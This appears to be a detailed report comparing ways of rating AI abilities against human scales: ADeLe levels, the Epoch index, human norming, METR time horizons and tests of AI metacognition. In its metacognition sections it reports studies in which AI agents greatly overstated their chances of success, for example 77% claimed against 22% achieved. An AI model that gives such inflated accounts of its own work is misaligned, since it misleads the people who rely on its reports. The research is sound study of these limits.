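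This can't be literally true. The logarithm of the odds is positive when success is above 50%, zero at 50% and negative below it. Repeatedly halving a positive number brings it closer to zero but never makes it negative, so success would approach 50% on ever harder questions without falling below it. A system that started below 50% would improve as questions got harder, because half of −2 is −1. Since the curve would never cross 50%, ADeLe could not use it to find an ability level.

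The system with 70% success at level 3 has log-odds of 0.85. Halving that gives 0.42, so the system would succeed on 60% of questions at level 6, whereas the logistic curve through its results at levels 3 and 4 predicts about 5%.

The curve that ADeLe fits follows a different rule:

log odds of success = slope × (ability − demand)

Each additional level of demand reduces the log odds of success by the same amount, so it divides the odds by the same factor. In the example, the odds fall from 2.33 at level 3 to 0.67 at level 4, so the factor is 3.5. The effect of doubling the demand depends on the starting level. Going from level 1 to level 2 divides the odds by 3.5, while going from level 3 to level 6 divides them by about 43.

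Zhou and colleagues may have meant that the odds halve, rather than the logarithm of the odds. That would at least be consistent, since the Rasch model can be written so that the odds of success equal ability divided by difficulty, and doubling the difficulty then halves the odds. But ADeLe doesn't fit that curve to its levels, and the curve would predict 54% success at level 6 in the example.

The formula for the fitted curve depends only on the difference between ability and demand. Adding 10 to both would not change the curve, so the fit provides no evidence that zero is a true zero. The problem is clearest in the rubric for how long a question takes, where levels are proportional to the logarithm of the time a person needs. If the level were simply the base-10 logarithm of the time in minutes, a 10-minute task would be at level 1 and a 100-minute task at level 2, twice as high. If we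 measured the time in seconds, the levels would be 2.78 and 3.78, and the longer task would be only 1.36 times as high.

The knowledge levels have a related problem. They correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. It is unclear what it would mean for undergraduate chemistry, at level 4, to demand exactly twice as much knowledge as middle school chemistry, at level 2.

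There is also little evidence for the more modest claim that the levels are equally spaced, as an interval scale requires. GPT-4o assigns whole numbers based on verbal descriptions, as an expert would, and a curve fitted to at most five points is a weak test of equal spacing. As with the OECD's levels, a rule could safely rely on the order of the levels, for instance on a system succeeding on more than half of the questions at level 3 and fewer than half at level 4, but not on a difference of 0.2 between two systems.

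### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

ADeLe sets the difficulty of a question with a rubric, while item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates it from test results. If many test-takers fail a question, including those who do well on the rest of the test, the question must be hard. The simplest version, the Rasch model, estimates one ability for each test-taker and one difficulty for each question. A second version also estimates how sharply each question separates strong from weak test-takers, and a third allows for lucky guesses.

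The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the second version, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Suppose benchmarks A and B separate models equally sharply, with a sharpness of 1. Model M scores 73% on A and 50% on B. On the logistic curve, M is 1 unit above A's difficulty and level with B's, so B is 1 unit harder than A. Model N, tested only on A, scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above A's difficulty and 1 unit above M. We can then predict that N would score about 73% on B.

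Linking tests this way is the method's main attraction. Developers rarely test their models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to be useful. The index can still compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 if a chain of shared benchmarks and models connects them.

Item response theory estimates depend on one another, so adding new models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, in turn, the scores of older models. Zhou and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for AI, where the population of systems changes every few months. An ADeLe ability score uses only one system's results, so new competitors can't affect it. But it depends on the rubrics and on how GPT-4o applies them, whereas item response theory doesn't require a judgment about what makes a question hard.

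The index also reduces a model's abilities to one number, although the ADeLe results suggest that these abilities do not always rise together. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason in steps were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. A small reasoning model and a large ordinary one could have the same index score for different reasons.

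### A checklist based on human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory from correlations between people's scores on different tests. It places general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities such as quantitative reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom.

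GPT-5's 57% depends on weighting the ten areas equally, at 10% each. GPT-5 received no points for storing new long-term memories. If that area counted double, GPT-5 would score 57 out of 110, or 52%.

ADeLe draws on the same theory but uses different parts of it. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed, which they considered uninformative about AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues include both. ADeLe has three scales for metacognition, which is not one of the ten areas in *A Definition of AGI*. A model that became much better at recognising the limits of its knowledge could therefore score higher on ADeLe but gain few or no points under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring.

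| | ADeLe | Epoch Capabilities Index | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How difficulty is set | Rubrics that GPT-4o applies to each question | Estimated from the results of many models | Researchers choose tests for each area |
| Result | 18 ability levels | One number | Ten scores and a total |
| Can new models change old scores? | No | Yes | No |
| Separate result for metacognition | Yes, three | No | No |

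### Whether the methods agree, and what agreement would prove

No one appears to have published a study comparing all three methods on the same models. The ADeLe preprint includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1, while *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the two papers have no models in common. Even if the preprint also covered GPT-4 and GPT-5, two models would be too few to show whether the methods agree, because unrelated rankings of two models match half the time.

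*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses ADeLe to follow language models over time and finds that almost all the trends are linear. One of these trends is in the length of the tasks that models can handle. That scale is logarithmic, so a linear trend means that the length grows exponentially, which fits METR's finding about time horizons. Because the two methods use different tasks, their agreement is modest evidence that models are becoming able to handle longer tasks.

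The LessWrong post did not find the faster rise that the Epoch index shows from 2024. Lewis's doubts about that rise apply here, but ADeLe could also have missed a real acceleration among the strongest models, because it has no questions above level 5. The two methods could rank every model in the same order and still give different rates of improvement.

Two methods can rank models in the same order without measuring the same ability, if the models range from very weak to very strong. Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, answered 10% of the ADeLe questions correctly, and o1 answered 84%, so almost any test of almost any ability would rank o1 higher. Across such a wide range, a measure of metacognition and a measure of chemistry would probably agree closely. Agreement is also less informative if two methods reuse the same benchmarks, because questions that leaked into a model's training data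 would raise its results on both.

Hernández-Orallo and Chen, who wrote the OECD's metacognition scale, and Kyllonen, who co-wrote its problem-solving scale, also co-wrote the ADeLe study. If ADeLe and the OECD's experts gave a system similar levels for metacognition, the reason might simply be that the same researchers had defined metacognition the same way in both.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test, measuring several abilities with several methods. Two measures of metacognition should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a measure of knowledge. If ADeLe's metacognition levels correlated at 0.7 with another metacognition test but at 0.9 with ADeLe's knowledge levels, the metacognition levels would mostly reflect general capability or some feature of the method.

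The most useful models for such a test are similar overall but have different strengths. In the ADeLe study, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than ten times as large, answered 68%. Since knowledge depends mostly on size and reasoning models do better at mathematics, Llama should score higher on a good knowledge test and the DeepSeek model on a good mathematics test. If the tests in *A Definition of AGI* also showed this pattern, that would be much better evidence than another ranking with o1 above Babbage.

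## Comparing AI with human populations

Many readers of a human-equivalence scale want to know how many people would do as well as a given system. The system's ADeLe levels don't show this, and the answer depends on which people it is compared with.

### Which people set the standard

GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the relevant fields answer about 70% of them correctly, and leading models 85–88%. By that standard, these models are above human level.

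How a weaker model that scored 60% compares with humans would depend on the comparison group. It would score lower than experts do in their own fields, but far higher than people with no scientific training, who could do little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It might even beat every individual expert on the whole test, because a chemist who answers 70% of the chemistry questions correctly would probably do much worse on the physics questions.

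Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world population as the reference group, since researchers too often rely on students, colleagues or online workers who are easy to recruit. They acknowledge that this choice could make "human level" easier for AI to reach, because the world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline. Large countries such as India and China would also strongly influence the results.

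They respond that the reference group only fixes the units, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre. Anyone can then place other groups on the same scale. Students who take PISA, for instance, might be above the world average in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge. This is a fair reply for researchers, but people who see "human level" in a headline probably won't realise that the reference population includes babies.

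An average also doesn't show how much people differ. Burden and colleagues compare two benchmarks on which people average 50%. Everyone scores 50% on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A model with three-quarters of the average human score would get 37.5%, which is worse than everyone on the first benchmark but better than three in eight people on the second.

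### Problems with human baselines

A human baseline is a group of people's result on a test, used for comparison with AI. In 2025, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed the baselines used in AI evaluations. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, report that the review found widespread problems, including small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no stated uncertainty.

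The number of people tested and the questions they answer can both affect whether a model is rated above or below humans. Suppose 20 people take a test and average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a model that scores 65% could be above or below the average of the population they came from. If the people answered easier questions than the model did, even a large sample would not make the comparison fair.

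*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also describe the resources these people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. These details help readers recognise a poor baseline. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference.

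Many benchmarks also lack human results for individual questions. A developer may report that people averaged 60%, but not which questions they found hard. Burden and colleagues recommend giving all participants the same instructions and recording their education and technical experience. If two groups take different tests, the tests should share some questions so that researchers can link the results.

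### Human norming and its limits

Burden and colleagues also propose human norming, which sets each level of a scale by the share of people who can solve tasks at that level. In their example for the EU, about 1 person in 10^l can solve a task at level l, so about one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and about one in a thousand at level 3.

The lower levels are fairly easy to norm. Burden and colleagues suggest recruiting people through an online platform and testing a few hundred questions for each ability, with dozens of answers per question. The upper levels are much harder to norm because almost nobody can solve the questions. The table shows the probability that none of 1,000 randomly chosen people would solve a question.

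| Level | Share of people who succeed | Chance that none of 1,000 people succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

If nobody in the sample succeeds, the question is almost certainly harder than level 2, but it could easily be at level 3, 4 or 5. To find the 95% upper bound on the true success rate p, we solve

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

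which gives p ≈ 0.3%. Level 3 corresponds to 0.1% and level 5 to 0.001%, so both are well within the bound. Ruling out level 4 would take about 30,000 people without a single success, and that is for one question.

Guessing also distorts the levels of multiple-choice questions. If a question has four options and everyone guesses, a quarter of people will get it right, and the formula will put the question at level 0.6 however hard it is. Norming the upper levels therefore requires open-ended questions or a correction for guessing.

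As one remedy, Burden and colleagues propose testing people on questions of moderate difficulty, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to harder levels. Small errors in the results grow quickly as the curve is extended. Suppose 50% of people succeed on questions with a demand level of 1, and 10% on questions at level 2. A logistic curve through these points predicts that about 1 person in 6,600 will succeed at level 5. If the second figure were 13%, which is well within the sampling error for 100 people, the prediction would be 1 in 2,000. The curve might also have the wrong shape, and researchers could check this only by testing people on the harder questions, which the method is meant to avoid.

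Researchers could instead test people who are likely to succeed. Suppose 30% of professional chemists can solve a question, and 1 person in 1,000 is a professional chemist. If nobody else can solve it, the whole population's success rate is 0.03%, or about level 3.5. But if 1 in 1,000 of the other people can solve it too, the rate is 0.13%, or about level 2.9. Choosing between these estimates would again require a very large sample of ordinary people. Burden and colleagues accept that targeted samples are biased, but say such samples can at least confirm that someone can solve the question.

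Another proposal is to have language models pick out the hardest questions, so that human experts need to attempt only those. This would save the experts' time, but they would never see a question that the models wrongly rated as easy for people.

### Estimating the world population's results with a language model

Romero and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Burden and colleagues, tried to norm the ADeLe scales without testing anyone new. They collected published results from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, a reasoning test taken by British volunteers aged 40 to 69, and a benchmark completed by 189 people in Britain and the United States. A language model rated the demands of each question using the ADeLe rubrics.

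Next, they asked language models to estimate how many people in the world would solve each question. In one PISA question, a man named Bernard takes steps 0.80 metres long. Students receive a formula that links step length to steps per minute, and must work out that Bernard walks 89.6 metres per minute, or about 5.4 kilometres per hour. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds tested solved it. They gave the model the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and told it to consider factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and cognitive decline.

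The estimate then gives the question a level:

level = −log10(share of the world population that succeeds)

Bernard's problem would be at level 1 if a model estimated that 10% of the world population would solve it. Another formula in the paper adds half a level to every result, so the same problem can have two different levels.

Under the 1-in-10^l rule, each additional ADeLe level should make success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to the average estimates at each level. They used only questions that demanded no other ability more than the one being studied.

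| ADeLe scale | How many times rarer success becomes with each level |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long a task takes) | 32 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

If these figures are right, the same ADeLe level means very different things for different abilities. A rise of three levels makes success about 300 times rarer in metacognition but only about four times rarer in comprehension. For understanding other minds, the estimated success rate rose with demand, probably because there were too few difficult questions. After recalibrating the scales, Romero and colleagues concluded that current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

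They consider the metacognition and knowledge scales already well calibrated, but this overstates the evidence. Going up three levels on the knowledge scale makes success about 130 times rarer, whereas good calibration would make it 1,000 times rarer. The fits are also rough. For metacognition, the line is fitted to at most five averages and explains 64% of the variation between them.

To check the language models' estimates, Romero and colleagues gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with the 6.8 points that would have resulted from assuming that everyone had done as well as the subgroup.

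On TIMSS, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and three of the five models were less accurate than the subgroup's unadjusted results. The unadjusted results also had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models' estimates. The comparison is approximate, because the unadjusted figures are averages over countries and the models' figures seem to pool all countries. Still, it gives little reason to trust the adjustments on a test like TIMSS.

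The models did best on countries such as the United States, England and Australia, where the correlation was about 0.59. In a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02. Romero and colleagues therefore argue that the method's errors are systematic, and that it becomes less accurate as a country's culture and schooling differ more from those the models represent best. Most of the world's population lives outside the countries where the method works well.

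This check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the full group and everyone had taken the same test. To norm a scale for the world's population, a model must use the results of 15-year-olds to estimate how people of every age would score, most of whom have never taken a similar test.

The models' estimates for that step varied widely. On TIMSS, the world estimates of DeepSeek's model differed from the students' actual results by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. A smaller difference isn't necessarily more accurate, because the world population may do much worse than schoolchildren who have just studied the subject. Romero and colleagues nevertheless treat it as better accuracy. If 60% of students solved a question, lowering that figure by 9 points would put the question at level 0.3, and lowering it by 44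 points would put it at 0.8. Only tests of more varied groups of people could show which estimate is closer.

### Whether the same tasks are hard for people and AI

Even perfect human norms would describe AI well only if the same tasks were hard for people and AI. Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. Suppose 90% of people solve task A, 60% solve task B and 30% solve task C. A somewhat weaker AI system might succeed on 77%, 36% and 14% of its attempts. Dividing the human odds of success on each task by the same number gives these rates. In that case, the human results would be a good guide to the system's. But if the system solved task C on 70% of its attempts instead of 14%, a task that is hard for people would be easy for the system, and no single level could describe its ability.

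A 2024 study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared language models' results on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, with how difficult the tasks are for people. According to Romero and colleagues, an ordinary S-shaped curve described how the models' success varied with difficulty. Burden and colleagues used data from the study to sort questions into four groups by the share of people who answered them correctly. The grouping lets researchers compare models across tasks as different as anagrams and science questions.

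A relationship between human and AI difficulty is a good start, but it can hide large departures from invariance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in the time people need.

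An AI agent's success can depend more on the kind of task than on how long the task would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives results for AI agents on the company's own research tasks. In October, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The gap between kinds of task was wider. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Length could explain some of that difference, since one kind of task may take longer than the other.

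Models have done poorly on some tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, so models may be unusually good at these compared with people.

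Romero and colleagues argue that people's errors and AI's errors are correlated if researchers choose a good measure of difficulty. The evidence supports this, but the correlation doesn't guarantee that tasks equally hard for people are equally hard for AI. A system that reaches level 3 in mathematics, by solving questions that 1 person in 1,000 can solve, may still fail at judgement tasks that equally few people can do. A human-normed scale therefore needs separate checks for different kinds of task, even when they appear to require the same ability.

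### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), compares AI with people by how long tasks take people, rather than by the share of people who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

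Working time and human norming, which rates a task by the share of people who succeed at it, can rank tasks in opposite orders. A radiologist might read a scan in ten minutes, though few other people could do it. Almost anyone could type up a large box of handwritten forms, but it might take 20 hours. Typing the forms would therefore rank as harder than reading the scan by working time, but easier by human norming.

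In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

These hours also depend on whose time METR counts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, describes the times as those of a generally skilled programmer and notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. A 27-hour task could take such a specialist less than three hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because they rarely penalise mistakes or require working with others.

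*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to test how much they depend on the human completion times. METR averages only successful human attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after five, METR would count it as a two-hour task, although a typical person might need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

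Differences between people matter more. An error as large as the typical spread between them would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If this also holds for the newest models, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours.

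The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times were twice as long, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The main exception would be an error that grew with the length of the task. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

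A time horizon also doesn't transfer directly to everyday work. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 to 41 times longer than these estimates.

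Part of the gap may come from unclear instructions, faulty tools and tasks that a computer can't easily check. Another part may come from whose working times are used for comparison. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who already know the company's code, a task that takes them three hours might take an outside programmer several days. The same agent could then have a short horizon when measured by the researchers' times and a long one when measured by the outside programmer's.

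## Experiments on whether AI metacognition can be rated

Anyone can check whether a person and an AI agent each finished the same programming task. Their metacognition is harder to compare because researchers have to infer it from what each says and does about its own answers.

Metacognition, or monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, covers several abilities. Suppose a student has answered every question on an exam with ten minutes left. If they expect to get 70% and do get 70%, their confidence is well calibrated. If they can point out which answers are probably wrong, they have good discrimination. Spending the last ten minutes on those answers is control, which means acting on that knowledge. Describing what went on in their mind as they worked is introspection.

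The OECD's level 2 for metacognition combines three of these abilities: calibration (measured confidence), discrimination (telling what one knows from what one doesn't) and control (adjusting one's approach). Level 3 requires more discrimination and control, on less familiar material. Neither level requires reports about internal states. Under the "most aspects" rule, a system with good calibration and discrimination could presumably reach level 2 even if it never used them to adjust its approach.

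### Models that are each right 70% of the time

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is 90% for every answer, while model B's is 90% for its right answers and 10% for its wrong ones.

A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

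calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − confidence|)

All of A's answers fall in one group, so its error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. B's answers fall in two groups, so its error is 0.7 × |1 − 0.90| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.10| = 0.10.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's stated confidences always tie, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. B scores a perfect 1.

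B beats A on both measures, but the measures can conflict. Model C always gives 70% confidence. Model D gives 100% when it is right and 99% when it is wrong, and is based on an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% when right, 10% when wrong | 0.10 | 1 |
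| C | Always 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 0.30 | 1 |

C has the best calibration and D the worst, but D is far more useful to someone who has time to check only 30 of the 100 answers. They would catch all 30 mistakes by checking D's least confident answers. With C, they would have to choose answers at random and would catch about nine mistakes. C would be better for someone who only wants to know how often a model is wrong. A single level for metacognition would have to rank one model above the other, or give both the same rank and hide the difference.

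### Separating self-monitoring from skill

Even a discrimination score can mislead, because a model that is better at a task usually has better information about whether its answers are right. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′. The ordinary d′ measures how well someone does the task, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, and the confidence ratings reflect only part of the available information.

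Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, with at least 10,000 trials per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. All the M-ratios were above 0.5 but below the ideal value of 1.

On the deleted-word task, GPT-5 performed much better than the other two models, with a d′ more than twice that of either, but its M-ratio, which measures how well it judged its own answers, was not clearly higher. The comparison between models also depended on the task. Mistral's M-ratio was 0.20 higher than DeepSeek's for positive and negative sentences, but their M-ratios did not differ significantly on deleted words.

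Good discrimination has practical value. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compares how much models' accuracy rises when they answer only the half of the questions they are most confident about. It rose more for models with more informative confidence (rank correlation 0.80). But their final accuracy depended mainly on how good they were to begin with, so a high rating for discrimination would not mean that a model makes few mistakes.

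### Confidence in people and in models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. A model receives a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It then estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and American life tables give the real probability. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

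The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The two groups' guesses scored almost the same on average (54.2% and 52.8%), so skill at the task explains little of the difference in calibration.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people and models did the same task. Both were overconfident, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

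These similarities are weaker evidence of a shared ability than they seem. Suppose a model's confidence stays at about 75% however hard the questions are. It will look 20 points overconfident on a test where it gets 55% right, and 20 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Any person or model whose confidence responds only weakly to difficulty will show this pattern, whatever produces the confidence.

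Overconfidence can be much greater when models work as agents on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini estimated after finishing their work that they had a 77% chance of success, but only 22% of their attempts succeeded. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through a task.

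Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. Servajean and Servajean report that all three of their models adjusted their answers sensibly when the prompt said that one answer carried a high risk. The models in these studies seem better at acting on their confidence than at calibrating it, which is another reason to rate control and calibration separately.

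### Games that avoid self-report

A model asked how sure it is may simply imitate the many examples in its training data of people expressing confidence or doubt. Researchers can't ask animals how sure they are, so they let them skip difficult trials and see which ones they skip. Ackerman adapted this method in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025).

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is the highest team score. The prompt includes results from earlier questions, which show how good the teammate is. A model that can predict which questions it would get wrong should pass those on. To check this, Ackerman compared each model's choices with its answers to the same questions on an earlier test.

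A model might also delegate a question because it looks hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for surface cues such as the question's topic, length and share of symbols. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After accounting for the cues, the correlation between a correct answer on the earlier test and a decision to answer in the game never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Correctness therefore explained at most 9% of the remaining variation in those decisions. Many models still did better than chance, and newer ones generally did better than older ones.

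Correctness is only a rough guide to how sure a model was, since a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Ackerman also measured how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. This predicted the model's decisions better than correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Surface cues often predicted the decisions just as well, and models sometimes misread them. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 helped its team beat the score that the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

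A second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so Ackerman also ran a version that told the model only that its earlier answer had been lost.

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the "lost" version and 60% in the "wrong" version has improved by 40 points out of a possible 80, which gives it a score of 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5. Ackerman considered whether they might be guessing, picking implausible options or adding randomness. These explanations failed on both multiple-choice sets for only three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1.

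The models that did well at this game were different from those that did well at delegating. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one.

### Knowing oneself or knowing which questions are hard

Ackerman could control only for surface cues that someone had thought to measure. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, used other models as the control. They took questions from six benchmarks and, before 20 models tried each one, asked them whether they could answer it. If models' predictions reflect their own strengths, Claude, for example, should usually do better than Gemini on questions that Claude predicts it can answer and Gemini predicts it can't.

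On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance averaged only 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

Even this shared sense of difficulty was of limited use. Its correlation with how hard the general-knowledge questions really were for the models was 0.59, but this fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed. On a mathematics benchmark, the combined judgement of all the models predicted GPT-4o's successes with a discrimination score of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own judgements.

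Mathematics seemed to be an exception, because differences in confidence predicted differences in performance even among equally accurate models. But the reasoning models often solved the problem to decide whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it.

That definition is stricter than a capability rating needs. A person asked whether they can solve an equation may well try the first few steps. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, not how, so by their standard trying the problem first is legitimate. But this method fails when trying takes a lot of resources or can't be undone. For example, an agent that has to delete a database to find out whether it can restore one doesn't have useful self-knowledge.

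The study may also have missed weaker signs of self-knowledge. In the main comparison, each model gave one yes-or-no judgement per question, so a barely confident model and a certain one would both have answered yes.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested whether what 21 open models said about grammar and word prediction matched the probabilities they assigned to text. It found no evidence that a model's statements predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model would have.

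*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which models judged whether they had written a text at a high or low temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models did no better than chance, or than other models judging the same text. By contrast, Moran and Whiting cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models given extra training predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could.

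### What training and prompts do to confidence

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that large models could be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could learn to predict which questions they would get right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) investigated what such training teaches. The researchers trained 10 fairly small open models to estimate their accuracy on a question before answering it. The correlation between estimated and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The measurement also changed, from confidence that the untrained models stated in words to confidence that the researchers read from the trained models' internal activity.

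On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence estimates tracked their accuracy. On less familiar topics, the estimates tracked consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one answer, right or wrong. If a model assigns a 95% probability to one wrong option and 3% to the right one, its consistency is high, so its confidence will probably be high too, even though it will almost certainly be wrong.

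Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others. Its confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. In arithmetic, where the training and test questions were more alike, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. A rater who tested such a model only on familiar topics could easily overrate it, and the OECD's level 3 involves unfamiliar ones.

Other kinds of training may teach models to sound confident. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. This may be because reward models, the programs that score answers during this training, tend to give higher scores to confident answers. Moran and Whiting add that training on questions with checkable answers rewards neither wrong answers nor admissions of uncertainty, so guessing is always the better strategy.

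The Delegate Game avoids part of this problem because the model never has to describe its confidence. But training can also affect which option a model chooses. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves instead of delegating them, GPT-5 most of all. A poor score might mean that a model lacks self-knowledge, or that it has some but tends not to delegate.

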